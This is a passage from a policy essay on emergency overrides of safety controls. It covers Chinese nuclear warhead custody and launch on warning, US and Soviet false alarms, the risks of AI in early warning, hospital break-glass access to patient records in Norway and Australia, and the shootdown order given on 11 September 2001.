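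Some analysts believe that crews of the mobile DF-26 missile, which can reach American bases in Guam, can swap its conventional warhead for a nuclear one in the field. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the swap is so simple, since the nuclear mission needs special equipment and people. If crews do plan to make the swap, someone has to bring nuclear warheads near the launchers beforehand.

The Pentagon believes China intends to adopt launch on warning, which Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike". In 2019 Cunningham expected China to need about another decade to get a working system of warning satellites. The Pentagon counted five such satellites by early 2025 and says that the Rocket Force practises launching on warning.

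In a November 2021 exercise, the organizers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. A battalion would usually evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. Chinese accounts did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear or conventional role. If it was conventional, the exercise shows only that a commander used his initiative. A nuclear battalion could launch that quickly only if the formal order had already arrived, could arrive within five minutes, or was no longer necessary.

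In principle, launching on warning leaves the decision with Beijing, but it gives several people much less time to discuss whether the warning is genuine, and a courier would be too slow. Some Chinese strategists object that it leaves little margin for a false alarm, and others dispute whether it is consistent with the no-first-use pledge.

Kristensen and colleagues do not think the evidence proves that China has changed its policy. For decades it has had a few missiles in silos, with plans to arm them in a crisis and launch them before an attack could destroy them. The new silos and satellites may serve the same plan on a larger scale. The United States and Russia have similar forces and warning systems, which both insist are stabilizing. Under its plan, China could keep its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime and still launch quickly in a crisis, if its leaders recognized the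 crisis in time.

### Submarines beyond the reach of a courier

Central custody is harder to maintain for submarines. If the Navy kept the warheads ashore, a submarine on patrol would have to return to port to collect them before it could retaliate, and an enemy could find it there.

China has six missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each. The Pentagon says they began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021, but the patrols seem to have gaps. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed four of the submarines at the naval base on Hainan island and two at a shipyard in the north, so none was at sea.

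Some American officials have privately told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed it. Arming them would be a major change for the Central Military Commission, which has been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed services. In July 2025 state television showed a sailor on patrol saying his unit would fire "without hesitation" if ordered. His remark is evidence that the crew is willing to obey, but it doesn't show whether the submarine carried nuclear warheads.

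If the submarines are armed, China must decide what a crew should do after losing contact with Beijing, since a liaison officer cannot reach a submerged submarine. Drawing on the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, Cunningham writes that this may lead the leaders to consider predelegation, though she does not claim that they have done so.

China has alternatives to predelegation. It could require a code from shore, as the United States does, or rely on sealed letters, as Britain does. It could also send its submarines out unarmed and load them in a crisis, which would preserve central custody but put the submarines in port at a dangerous time.

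China may face less pressure to choose if its submarines stay close to home. They are noisier than American and Russian submarines, so Kristensen and colleagues expect China to keep them in protected waters nearby during a war. Ships and aircraft already seem to escort them in the South China Sea. Commanders could probably communicate with a submarine there more easily than with one in the open Pacific, and an escort might relay an order, though these are inferences from how the submarines operate.

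On the other hand, Wu suggests that missile submarines and ordinary attack submarines receive signals from the same two transmitting stations. In a conventional war, the United States might bomb these stations to cripple the attack submarines and unintentionally cut off the missile submarines. If the missile submarines' crews had authority to fire after losing contact, the attack could put that authority into effect. If they had no such authority, the attack might leave part of China's deterrent unable to receive launch orders. Either risk would give Chinese leaders a reason to act before they lost the stations.

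### Who has to agree

Cunningham, citing a Chinese military text from 2015, writes that an alert or a launch requires approval from both the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The government's statement of April 2026 mentions only the Commission. It might omit the Standing Committee because it was about military command, or because the Standing Committee's approval is not a separate step.

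Even if the rule requires two bodies, it may not require two independent decisions. Xi Jinping heads both, and China's constitution gives the Commission's chairman overall responsibility for its work. China has published no law on nuclear command that explains whether members vote, whether any of them can block a decision, or whether Xi can decide alone. If he can decide alone, he is the only leader with a veto, and the others are advisers.

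The only known alert of Chinese nuclear forces raises doubts about whether China's leaders would decide collectively. During a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Marshal Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, put the armed forces on alert on 17 October 1969. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai write that his order explicitly included the missile force. Regulations had placed that force under the Commission's direct control two years earlier. Little reliable evidence survives about Lin's intentions or the nuclear units' role, and Wu notes that the missiles could not have reached a Soviet city. The alert took place during the Cultural Revolution, so it may show little about how China's leaders would behave now.

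Recent removals of senior officers are better evidence about the present. In July 2023 an anti-corruption investigation led to the removal of the Rocket Force's commander, its political commissar and several other senior officers. The new commander and political commissar came from the Navy and the Air Force. In October Li Shangfu, the Minister of National Defence and a Commission member, also lost his post. American intelligence agencies had found that corruption was undermining the missile force and had left it with silo lids that did not work properly.

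Kristensen and colleagues infer that Xi is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times while he is purging its leaders. This is plausible, since a leader who distrusts his officers has good reason to keep warheads separate from missiles. But the inference depends on his motives, which might change. The Pentagon expects the purges to disrupt the military in the short term but thinks they could eventually make it more capable. Xi might trust officers he has chosen himself with missiles that have warheads mounted.

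Unless Xi fills the empty seats, the removals also shrink the Commission, whose members are supposed to agree to a launch. The effect depends on the Commission's decision rule, which nobody outside knows. Suppose a commission of seven decides by majority, so that any four members can authorize a launch. If removals leave three members and the rule requires a majority of sitting members, two can authorize a launch. If the rule still requires four votes, the commission cannot authorize anything. If the chairman can decide alone, his legal power does not change, but fewer people are in a position to talk him out of a mistake.

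A small commission would also be easier to decapitate because an enemy would have fewer people to find. If Xi were killed, it might be unclear who could lawfully give the order. The remaining members may be less willing to object after seeing colleagues removed, although the known cases concerned corruption, not disagreements about nuclear weapons.

Central custody therefore makes it very hard for anyone to launch without Xi's approval, at least while the warheads are in storage. It gives much less protection against a launch that Xi orders. Other leaders might persuade him to wait. If they don't, the people best placed to stop the launch are the soldiers who guard, move and fit the warheads, but they are trained to obey the Commission strictly and have little reason to think that refusing is part of their job.

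## False alarms when sensors declare the emergency

If China adopts launch on warning, it will rely on satellites and radars to show when an emergency has begun, as the United States and Russia have for decades. Unlike a commander who wants to fire, a sensor has no motive to declare an emergency. But sensors sometimes indicate attacks that are not happening, and officials then have only minutes to find out.

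### How few minutes launch on warning leaves

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, gives two reasons why governments want the option of launching on warning. The option makes retaliation more certain, and it gives a country that fears losing missiles in vulnerable silos less reason to strike first. But leaders who use it must decide quickly, with little information beyond what the warning system provides.

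Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, compared how much warning the United States and Russia would have of a missile attack. Both countries use satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track objects in flight. Analysts usually assume that a reliable warning needs both. In most of his scenarios, the United States would have that confirmation 20 to 25 minutes before the first warhead landed. Russia might have it only 10 to 17 minutes before, because American submarines can fire from close to Russian territory and Russia's radars are near the targets they protect. In that time, officials would have to check the alarm, reach the leader and send an order to the crews.

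The Pentagon once called William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom told Brzezinski that the experience made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. The report was a false alarm, probably the one of 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile.

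### What an American alarm set off

An American alarm started a series of conferences and did not authorize anyone to launch. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation of that year's alarms, describes the process. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. Only a missile attack conference would include the President.

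Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, roughly one every four days, about possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed, and nobody ever convened a missile attack conference.

One of the four involved a real launch. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine launched four missiles in an exercise, and the early flight path of one was consistent with impact in the United States. The sensors had worked correctly, but the officers still had to judge what the launch meant.

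### The test data of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and its alternate command post showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the apparent attack had all the signs of an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President on board.

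According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles six minutes after the alarm, and the officers stood down. NORAD staff later told Senator Hart they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

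The next major alarm came from the communications equipment. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a blank attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later showed more. A 46-cent chip had apparently failed and was turning some of the zeros into twos.

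SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens later showed missiles from submarines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts.

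The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference automatically triggered take-off preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening, and it stayed up for several hours.

Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and SAC crews started their engines again. That afternoon, the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) noted that the information was almost identical to that of 3 June. A faulty chip remains the likely cause, though Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again.

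Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and the steps SAC took were reversible. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments could be right, since a bomber crew can start its engines too early without anyone being close to deciding to launch.

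Both faults arose after data had left the sensors, so comparing satellites with radars would not have caught them if the command posts had seen only NORAD's processed results. But the command posts could also see data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. Before the June alarms, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterward, SAC told him to compare the direct data with NORAD's results first under most conditions.

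### The call to Brzezinski

According to a story Brzezinski told Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, one false alarm nearly reached the President. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

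The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the warning to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, and a fault that turned zeros into twos could easily produce the figure 2,200. Gates, however, blamed exercise tapes, so he or Brzezinski may have combined the two alarms. If the story is broadly right, an adviser without access to the raw data had accepted the warning while the officers who could see the data were dismissing it.

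### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The best-known false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. A computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellites' visual images did not show the launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge, reported that the alarm was false.

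Petrov later gave other reasons for his judgement. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite bad relations between the two countries, and that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles. He also knew the system had given false alarms before. It had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellites' signals in difficult lighting.

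Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerated. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the chain to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognized it as false without Petrov.

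Even if they had believed the alarm, Soviet missile forces could not have launched immediately, because in peacetime they were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The duty officer at the General Staff would first have had to set up a conference call, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would have sent a "preliminary command" that connected the launch system. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to fire.

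On this account, Petrov had no veto, since withholding his report could not have stopped a launch. Confirming the alarm would not have been enough to cause one either. His work was still valuable because it gave better evidence to the people who had a say in the decision.

This is only somewhat reassuring, for two reasons. First, the documentary record of Soviet accidents is almost nonexistent, so the lack of evidence that anyone took the alarm seriously proves little. Second, General Korobushin's claim that the Soviet military's main aim was to launch as soon as it detected an attack contradicts Podvig's account. Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union could technically have launched on warning, but argues that its late radar detection made this extremely risky and that planners relied on enough missiles surviving an attack.

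The preliminary command also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch under the same conditions as Perimeter. A false alarm that led to this command would not have launched anything, but it would have removed a safeguard during a crisis.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km. The Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site.

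President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for the leaders' conference call, to talk to his military commanders. The incident has become known as the time a Russian president came close to launching. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the terminal at all during the alarm. No disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials only showed it to him the day after. If he did use it, he could at most have helped to send the preliminary command, and there is no account of anyone sending it.

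It is therefore unclear who decided that the rocket was harmless, or how long the decision took. The news agency Interfax reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. As in March 1980, the rocket was real, so a second sensor might only have confirmed it. The notice from Norway would have shown that the rocket was harmless.

### What one alarm is worth

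The probability that an alarm means an attack depends on how rare attacks are as well as how accurate the sensor is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over ten million days, there would be about 100 attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 percent of alarms would mean an attack.

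| What raises the alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1 percent |
| Two sensors that agree, with independent errors | 98 | About 10 | About 91 percent |
| Two sensors that agree, when a tenth of false alarms affect both | 98 | About 1,000 | About 9 percent |

A second sensor greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm, but only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* identifies two ways that independence can fail. The error may arise outside the sensors, as it did with the faulty computer chip in 1980, or a harmless event may look like a launch to both of them. For example, an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead would give off the same heat and follow the same flight path as a nuclear-armed one.

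The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day, about half of single-sensor alarms would be real. Petrov reasoned this way when he thought a surprise attack unlikely. But leaders can't measure the chance of an attack, and may overestimate it when frightened. Barrett points out that one side may believe it is in a crisis when the other does not. A crisis can also make minor alarms more dangerous, because officials may have to decide before they have finished checking them.

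If a single sensor could suspend everyone else's veto, then on the illustrative figures it would do so about once every three years, and in 99 cases out of 100 there would be no attack. The veto holders would usually be alive, available and opposed to firing. A path that opens this often can reasonably unlock only reversible steps, such as starting an aircraft's engines. Even at the 91 percent figure, about one alarm in eleven would be false, which is far too many for a path that unlocks a nuclear launch.

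### Do people do better?

Brown told Carter that false alarms would continue, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this was too optimistic. He argues that if the 1979 or 1980 alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have sent the bombers into the air or done something worse.

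People also cause false alarms and believe them. In January 1978, while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling his superiors. It simulated an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres. All but one recognized the mistake, and that one put its unit on alert.

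An officer is like another imperfect sensor. Suppose he reviews the alarms in the last row of the table and dismisses nine in ten false alarms, but also one in ten real attacks. An alarm he accepts then has about a 47 percent chance of being a real attack, compared with 9 percent without him. If time pressure leads him to accept half the false alarms, the chance drops to about 15 percent, which is still better than without him but too low to justify a launch.

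The value of a person judging an alarm depends mostly on whether he has evidence that the sensors do not share. Petrov had the visual picture and SAC had a telephone line to NORAD, but Brzezinski had only Odom's calls until the last one. Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate the job of deciding whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it, because both would happen under great pressure and require different judgements. They heard no disagreement, although almost nobody had formally studied the idea.

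Scepticism is also risky. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether crews who had become good at recognizing bad data could cope with a real attack that began with bad data. An enemy might even cause false alarms deliberately so that operators would ignore the real one. This matters less to a country with submarines that can retaliate later, since it can doubt a real warning for an hour and still respond.

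### Artificial intelligence in early warning

The debate over AI and nuclear weapons that Schwartz and Horowitz discuss in their 2026 papers is mainly about whether a computer should decide to launch. AI could also be used earlier, to judge whether an attack is happening. A promise to keep people in control of the launch decision would not prevent this, and people who rely on a program's assessment of the attack may have little reason to refuse to launch.

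Thousands of display conferences dealt with natural heat sources and sensor adjustments. Software that learned to recognize these could leave officers more time for the alarms that mattered. Such software might also have compared the Olenegorsk radar track with Norway's announcement, or detected in seconds that the command posts were receiving different numbers. Sorting alarms faster could give leaders several more minutes to think, provided that governments did not respond by shortening their procedures.

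One objection that Schwartz and Horowitz collect is the lack of real nuclear attacks to learn from. It is especially serious here because developers would have to train the software largely on simulations. The false data in 1979 was itself a simulated attack, so a program trained on similar material might have been very confident that the attack was real. A program that combined satellite and radar data could also make the two less independent, because a single flaw in it would affect both.

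Podvig's 2006 warning about upgrading Russia's decaying radars and satellites also applies here. Operators who distrust a system are slower to act on its mistakes, so a more reliable system can be more dangerous if their trust grows faster than its accuracy. Suppose a new program cuts serious false alarms from ten a decade to two, but raises the chance that leaders act on each one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The expected number of mistaken launches doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 a decade. Podvig thought a sudden upgrade especially risky because operators would have no time to learn how far to trust it. He offers no measurements of trust, so his argument supports caution but does not show that better warning is harmful overall.

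One way to limit the danger is to use AI only to find reasons to doubt an alarm. A mistake would then delay or prevent retaliation, a serious failure for a country that depends on vulnerable silos, but it would not start a war. But if officers came to treat an alarm as confirmed whenever the AI found no reason to doubt it, they would be relying on the AI to declare the emergency.

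## Hospital records and emergencies declared by the user

Hospitals usually let the person who wants to bypass the rules decide whether there is an emergency. Under break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, a doctor or nurse without permission to open a patient's electronic record can open it anyway by declaring an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design for a health card, lists the usual conditions: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

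President Johnson's commanders had similar latitude when they judged that calling him would take too long, but none is known to have used it. Clinicians declare emergencies often enough for researchers to count them.

### Why hospitals let staff overrule the lock

Hospitals usually grant access by role, so a nurse might be able to open only the records of patients on her own ward. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* explains that these limits are hard to enforce in a large hospital, which works around the clock and handles several thousand data accesses a day. In a family doctor's office, colleagues know one another and would notice somebody prying. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis.

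Hystad (2014) points out in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (access control in electronic patient records) that health care systems allow access in case of doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems, such as those in nuclear plants, deny it.

Wrongly refusing an emergency request for a patient's records can do far more harm than wrongly granting one. A doctor who cannot find out about an allergy may kill the patient, while a clerk who reads a neighbour's record invades her privacy, and the hospital can dismiss him for it. Let R be the harm of refusing a genuine request and W the harm of granting a false one. If a share p of requests is genuine, granting them all does less harm than refusing them all when p is greater than W ÷ (R + W). To take an invented figure, if a wrongful refusal were 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful access, the hospital should grant every request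 even if only one in 1,000 were genuine. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an easy exception will attract more false requests.

### How the exception became routine in Norway

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system. So many staff used exceptions to the system's access controls, and so often, that Røstad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit, and the reasons staff entered were too uninformative to help.

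*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, gives rounded figures for what appears to be the same study. About 45 percent of users had authorized themselves to open patient records, and together they had done so for about half of 100,000 patients.

Honest staff would have produced much the same log if the normal permissions did not match the way the hospital worked, so these figures do not show that staff were snooping. But a dishonest entry is very hard to find among so many honest ones, especially when nobody has recorded a useful reason for any of them. The hospital could no longer rely on the restriction to keep anybody out.

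Better default permissions are the obvious remedy. A Norwegian master's thesis by Magnussen and Stavik used simulation to compare two models of hospital access control. In the role-based model, permissions follow a person's job and ward. In the decision-based model, a decision to treat a patient gives the people treating her access to the relevant parts of her record, whatever their department. Magnussen and Stavik found that emergency features could override nearly every security measure in the role-based systems, and staff used them extensively in everyday work. At a large hospital, checking the whole log was unfeasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large job. They expected the decision-based model to help, and to save staff time spent unblocking records.

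Hystad's later findings are less encouraging. He questioned clinicians and system managers in several rounds about their experience of decision-based access, and took reports from one hospital trust's database. Clinicians still needed to use exceptions often to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs. The new rules still did not fit the course of treatment well enough. Exceptions may have become less common than under the old model, but the database reports covered two months of 2013 and could not show this on their own.

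### A low rate in Australia, and the reason for it

My Health Record, the Australian government's online summary of patients' health information, covers about nine in ten Australians. By default, any registered provider involved in a patient's care can open the patient's record. Patients can set a code to keep providers out, but providers can override it if there is a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety, or to the public. ANMJ's *The break glass function in My Health Record*, an article for nurses and midwives, advises that providers should rarely need to override a code. Patients can choose to receive a message whenever a provider does so.

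The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the emergency function in 2019. Providers had used it 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019, about 0.1 percent of all accesses to the system. Only 8.2 percent of the emergency uses opened a record on which the patient had set any restriction, so in the rest the provider had no restriction to override.

The Norwegian figures count patients and staff while the Australian ones count accesses, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The Australian rate is low mainly because there were so few restrictions to override. By June 2019, patients had set an access code on 27,215 records, or 0.1 percent of the total. Broad default permissions reduce the number of exceptions because people already have the access an exception would grant. An organization can therefore report a very low rate of emergency use even when its members have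 hardly any power to refuse access.

In 2022 providers used the emergency access function 6,557 times, or about 546 times a month. That was more than two and a half times the rate in March 2019. Emergency access may not have become a larger share of all use, because use of the whole system may have grown as quickly.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, then asked 300 family doctors' clinics and pharmacies about the emergency access function. It published the results in 2024 as *Handling of personal information: emergency access in the My Health Record system*. The system's logs showed that all 300 had used the function in 2022, but 145 of the 222 that answered a question about this (65 percent) said they had not. Fewer than 13 percent of respondents reviewed their access logs.

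More than 63 percent gave no reason that matched the function's intended purpose. The most common of the other reasons was that the patient had consented, which may make the access lawful but does not make it an emergency. Some people had used the function to open their own records. Only 14 respondents gave no lawful reason, but many did not know about their own organization's use and could hardly have reported misuse. In guidance sent afterwards, the OAIC told staff not to use the function to demonstrate the software, get around a forgotten code or check the vaccination status of job applicants. Most of this use seems to have been for convenience, since pressing the button was easier than finding out whether it was needed.

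### What review and punishment can do

Australian providers used the function so rarely that the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, could ask for a written explanation of every use, which would have been impractical at Norwegian rates. Even so, ANAO found that some providers never replied and that some replies indicated a possible breach of the law. Neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the Information Commissioner.

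The law provides for civil and criminal penalties, but according to OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities* (2025), the Commissioner has never brought civil penalty proceedings over My Health Record. Notifications of data breaches across the whole system fell from 39 to 18 in the latest year, but it is hard to attribute the fall to a sanction that the regulator has not used. Providers may have reported less. Of the 16 respondents to the 2023 survey that had noticed possible misuse of emergency access, six said they had told the agency and five the regulator.

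None of these studies compared the rate of exceptions before and after a hospital began to review every use or punish misuse, so the effect of either measure is still a matter of judgement. Partial review probably works best against repeated misuse. If reviewers check 2 percent of exceptions at random, somebody who pries once has a 1 in 50 chance of being checked, while somebody who pries 50 times has about a 64 percent chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A hospital can accept missing most people who pry once, because its worst problem is the employee who does it regularly.

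### Why the design does not carry over to lethal force

Review afterwards cannot make a diagnosis secret again, but the patient can still read the log, complain and receive compensation. The immediate report to the President that Eisenhower's 1957 draft required would have helped in deciding what to do next, but it could not have brought back anyone the weapon had killed.

The harms also compare differently for weapons than for hospital records. A wrongful use of a weapon may kill as many people as a wrongful refusal, in which case the emergency bypass should open only if more than half of all declarations are genuine. If a wrongful use is 100 times worse, because it starts a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened, about 99 percent must be genuine. A system in which people declare emergencies for convenience falls far short of that. Catching habitual offenders doesn't help either,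 because a single false declaration could cause the catastrophe.

Finally, the person who declares the emergency may control the reviewer. A nurse does not appoint the hospital's auditors or the privacy regulator, but a president may appoint the officials who would investigate him, and a general who has seized power may decide whether there is an investigation. Even an honest commander might expect that nobody would be left to investigate after a nuclear war. The threat of punishment is therefore a weaker deterrent in a nuclear war than in a hospital.

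Break-glass rules can still suit the reversible parts of handling weapons. For example, the US Air Force has an emergency exception to the two-person rule, but it does not let an airman use the weapon.

### Who should declare the emergency

Instead of relying on the user to declare an emergency, a system can rely on a sensor or an independent third party. Any of the three can open the bypass when there is no emergency or leave it closed during one.

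| Who declares the emergency | Why the path may open wrongly | Why it may stay shut wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | A fault or harmless event looks like an emergency, or an enemy fakes the signal | The sensor is broken, or its designers did not foresee this kind of emergency |
| The user | Declaring is convenient or serves his interests | He is dead, does not know the path exists or fears punishment |
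| An independent third party | The requester deceives or pressures him, or he approves everything | He is asleep, dead or out of contact |

Relying on a sensor to detect emergencies protects against people declaring them out of self-interest, but it also produces false signals, which usually outnumber real ones when emergencies are rare. An enemy who learns what the sensor detects may also be able to imitate it. Some designs for medical records go partway toward replacing the user's judgment with a sensor. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes acting on verified evidence of an emergency instead of a clinician's word, and releasing only the relevant records. The narrower release matters as much as the evidence, because it limits the damage when the evidence is wrong.

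Users know most about what is happening in front of them, and they are almost always present. Letting them declare the emergency avoids nearly all wrongful refusals but allows many wrongful openings. Naming a second person does not necessarily prevent these. In the code published with *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025), an emergency grant lists two physicians, expires, and must be confirmed within about a day. But either physician can confirm it, including the one who requested it, so the other cannot block it.

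An independent third party has no wish to use emergency access himself and can refuse a doubtful request, but a genuine emergency goes unanswered while he is out of reach. *Patient-centric health data sovereignty* (2023) tries to avoid this delay by giving a trusted government body automatic access to every record on the platform. The body can then respond quickly, but it can also open records without anyone's request. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), which is about computer systems generally, warns against such standing powers because an attacker who takes over the account gains them too. It recommends emergency accounts that can only ask for temporary access, with several people approving each request and an immediate alert to the security team. Waiting for those people to respond brings back the delay.

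Appointing deputies makes it more likely that someone can be reached to certify an emergency, but it can also make wrongful approval more likely. If any one of five people may certify, and each is unreachable a fifth of the time, independently of the others, all five will be unreachable only about once in 3,100 attempts. But if each would wrongly approve 5 percent of bad requests, someone who can ask all five in turn has about a 23 percent chance of finding one who agrees. Making the first answer final lowers that chance to 5 percent and keeps most of the gain in availability. Absences may not be independent in an attack on a command system, which is likely to cut off several of the five at once.

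## Shooting down an airliner when ministers have minutes

A government may have only minutes to decide whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner. If a general must get permission to fire, the aircraft may reach its target first, but a general who can decide alone may kill everyone on board by mistake. The United States and Germany both rewrote their rules after 11 September 2001 and made opposite choices about whether a general could give the order alone.

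### The order on 11 September

According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, NORAD had seven alert sites left in the United States on the day of the attacks, each with two fighters ready. Only two of the sites, in Massachusetts and Virginia, served the north-eastern sector, where all four hijacked aircraft were.

On September 11, 2001, the military had at most nine minutes' notice of any hijacking, and that was for the first aircraft to hit the World Trade Center. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*, the sector's battle commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked Major General Larry Arnold, who ran NORAD's continental region, for instructions. Arnold told him to send up fighters and "get authorities later". Arnold acted before he had permission, but he could still have called the fighters back.

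On September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized a shoot-down from a White House bunker while President Bush was away from Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*, a military aide told Cheney between 10:10 and 10:15 that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to fire. Cheney gave it, and gave it again when the aide reported the aircraft at 60 miles. The aircraft was United Airlines Flight 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, but the military did not yet know.

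It is unclear whether the President had already agreed. Cheney told the Commission that he was relying on an earlier call with Bush. There is no record of that call, according to American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*, which quotes the Commission's staff. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, was in the room and had heard no earlier discussion of the subject with the President. After "a quiet moment" he suggested that Cheney call Bush and confirm the order, and Cheney did. Days later Cheney said on television that Bush had made the decision and that he himself had "wholeheartedly concurred", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney: President OK'd plane shootdown*.

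The operational chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and does not include the Vice President. Graff (2019), in *Behind the 9/11 White House Order to Shoot Down U.S. Airliners*, doubts that the decision came directly from anyone in that chain. If Cheney had not spoken to the President by phone first, he used an unwritten emergency path, and the President could refuse only after the order had gone out.

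NORAD did not send out the order to shoot until 10:31, at least 13 minutes after Cheney's first authorization. The Commission's staff estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington by 10:23 if it had not crashed, according to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*. The fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia were circling the capital by then, but their pilots had instructions only to "ID type and tail", and nobody had told them why they were there.

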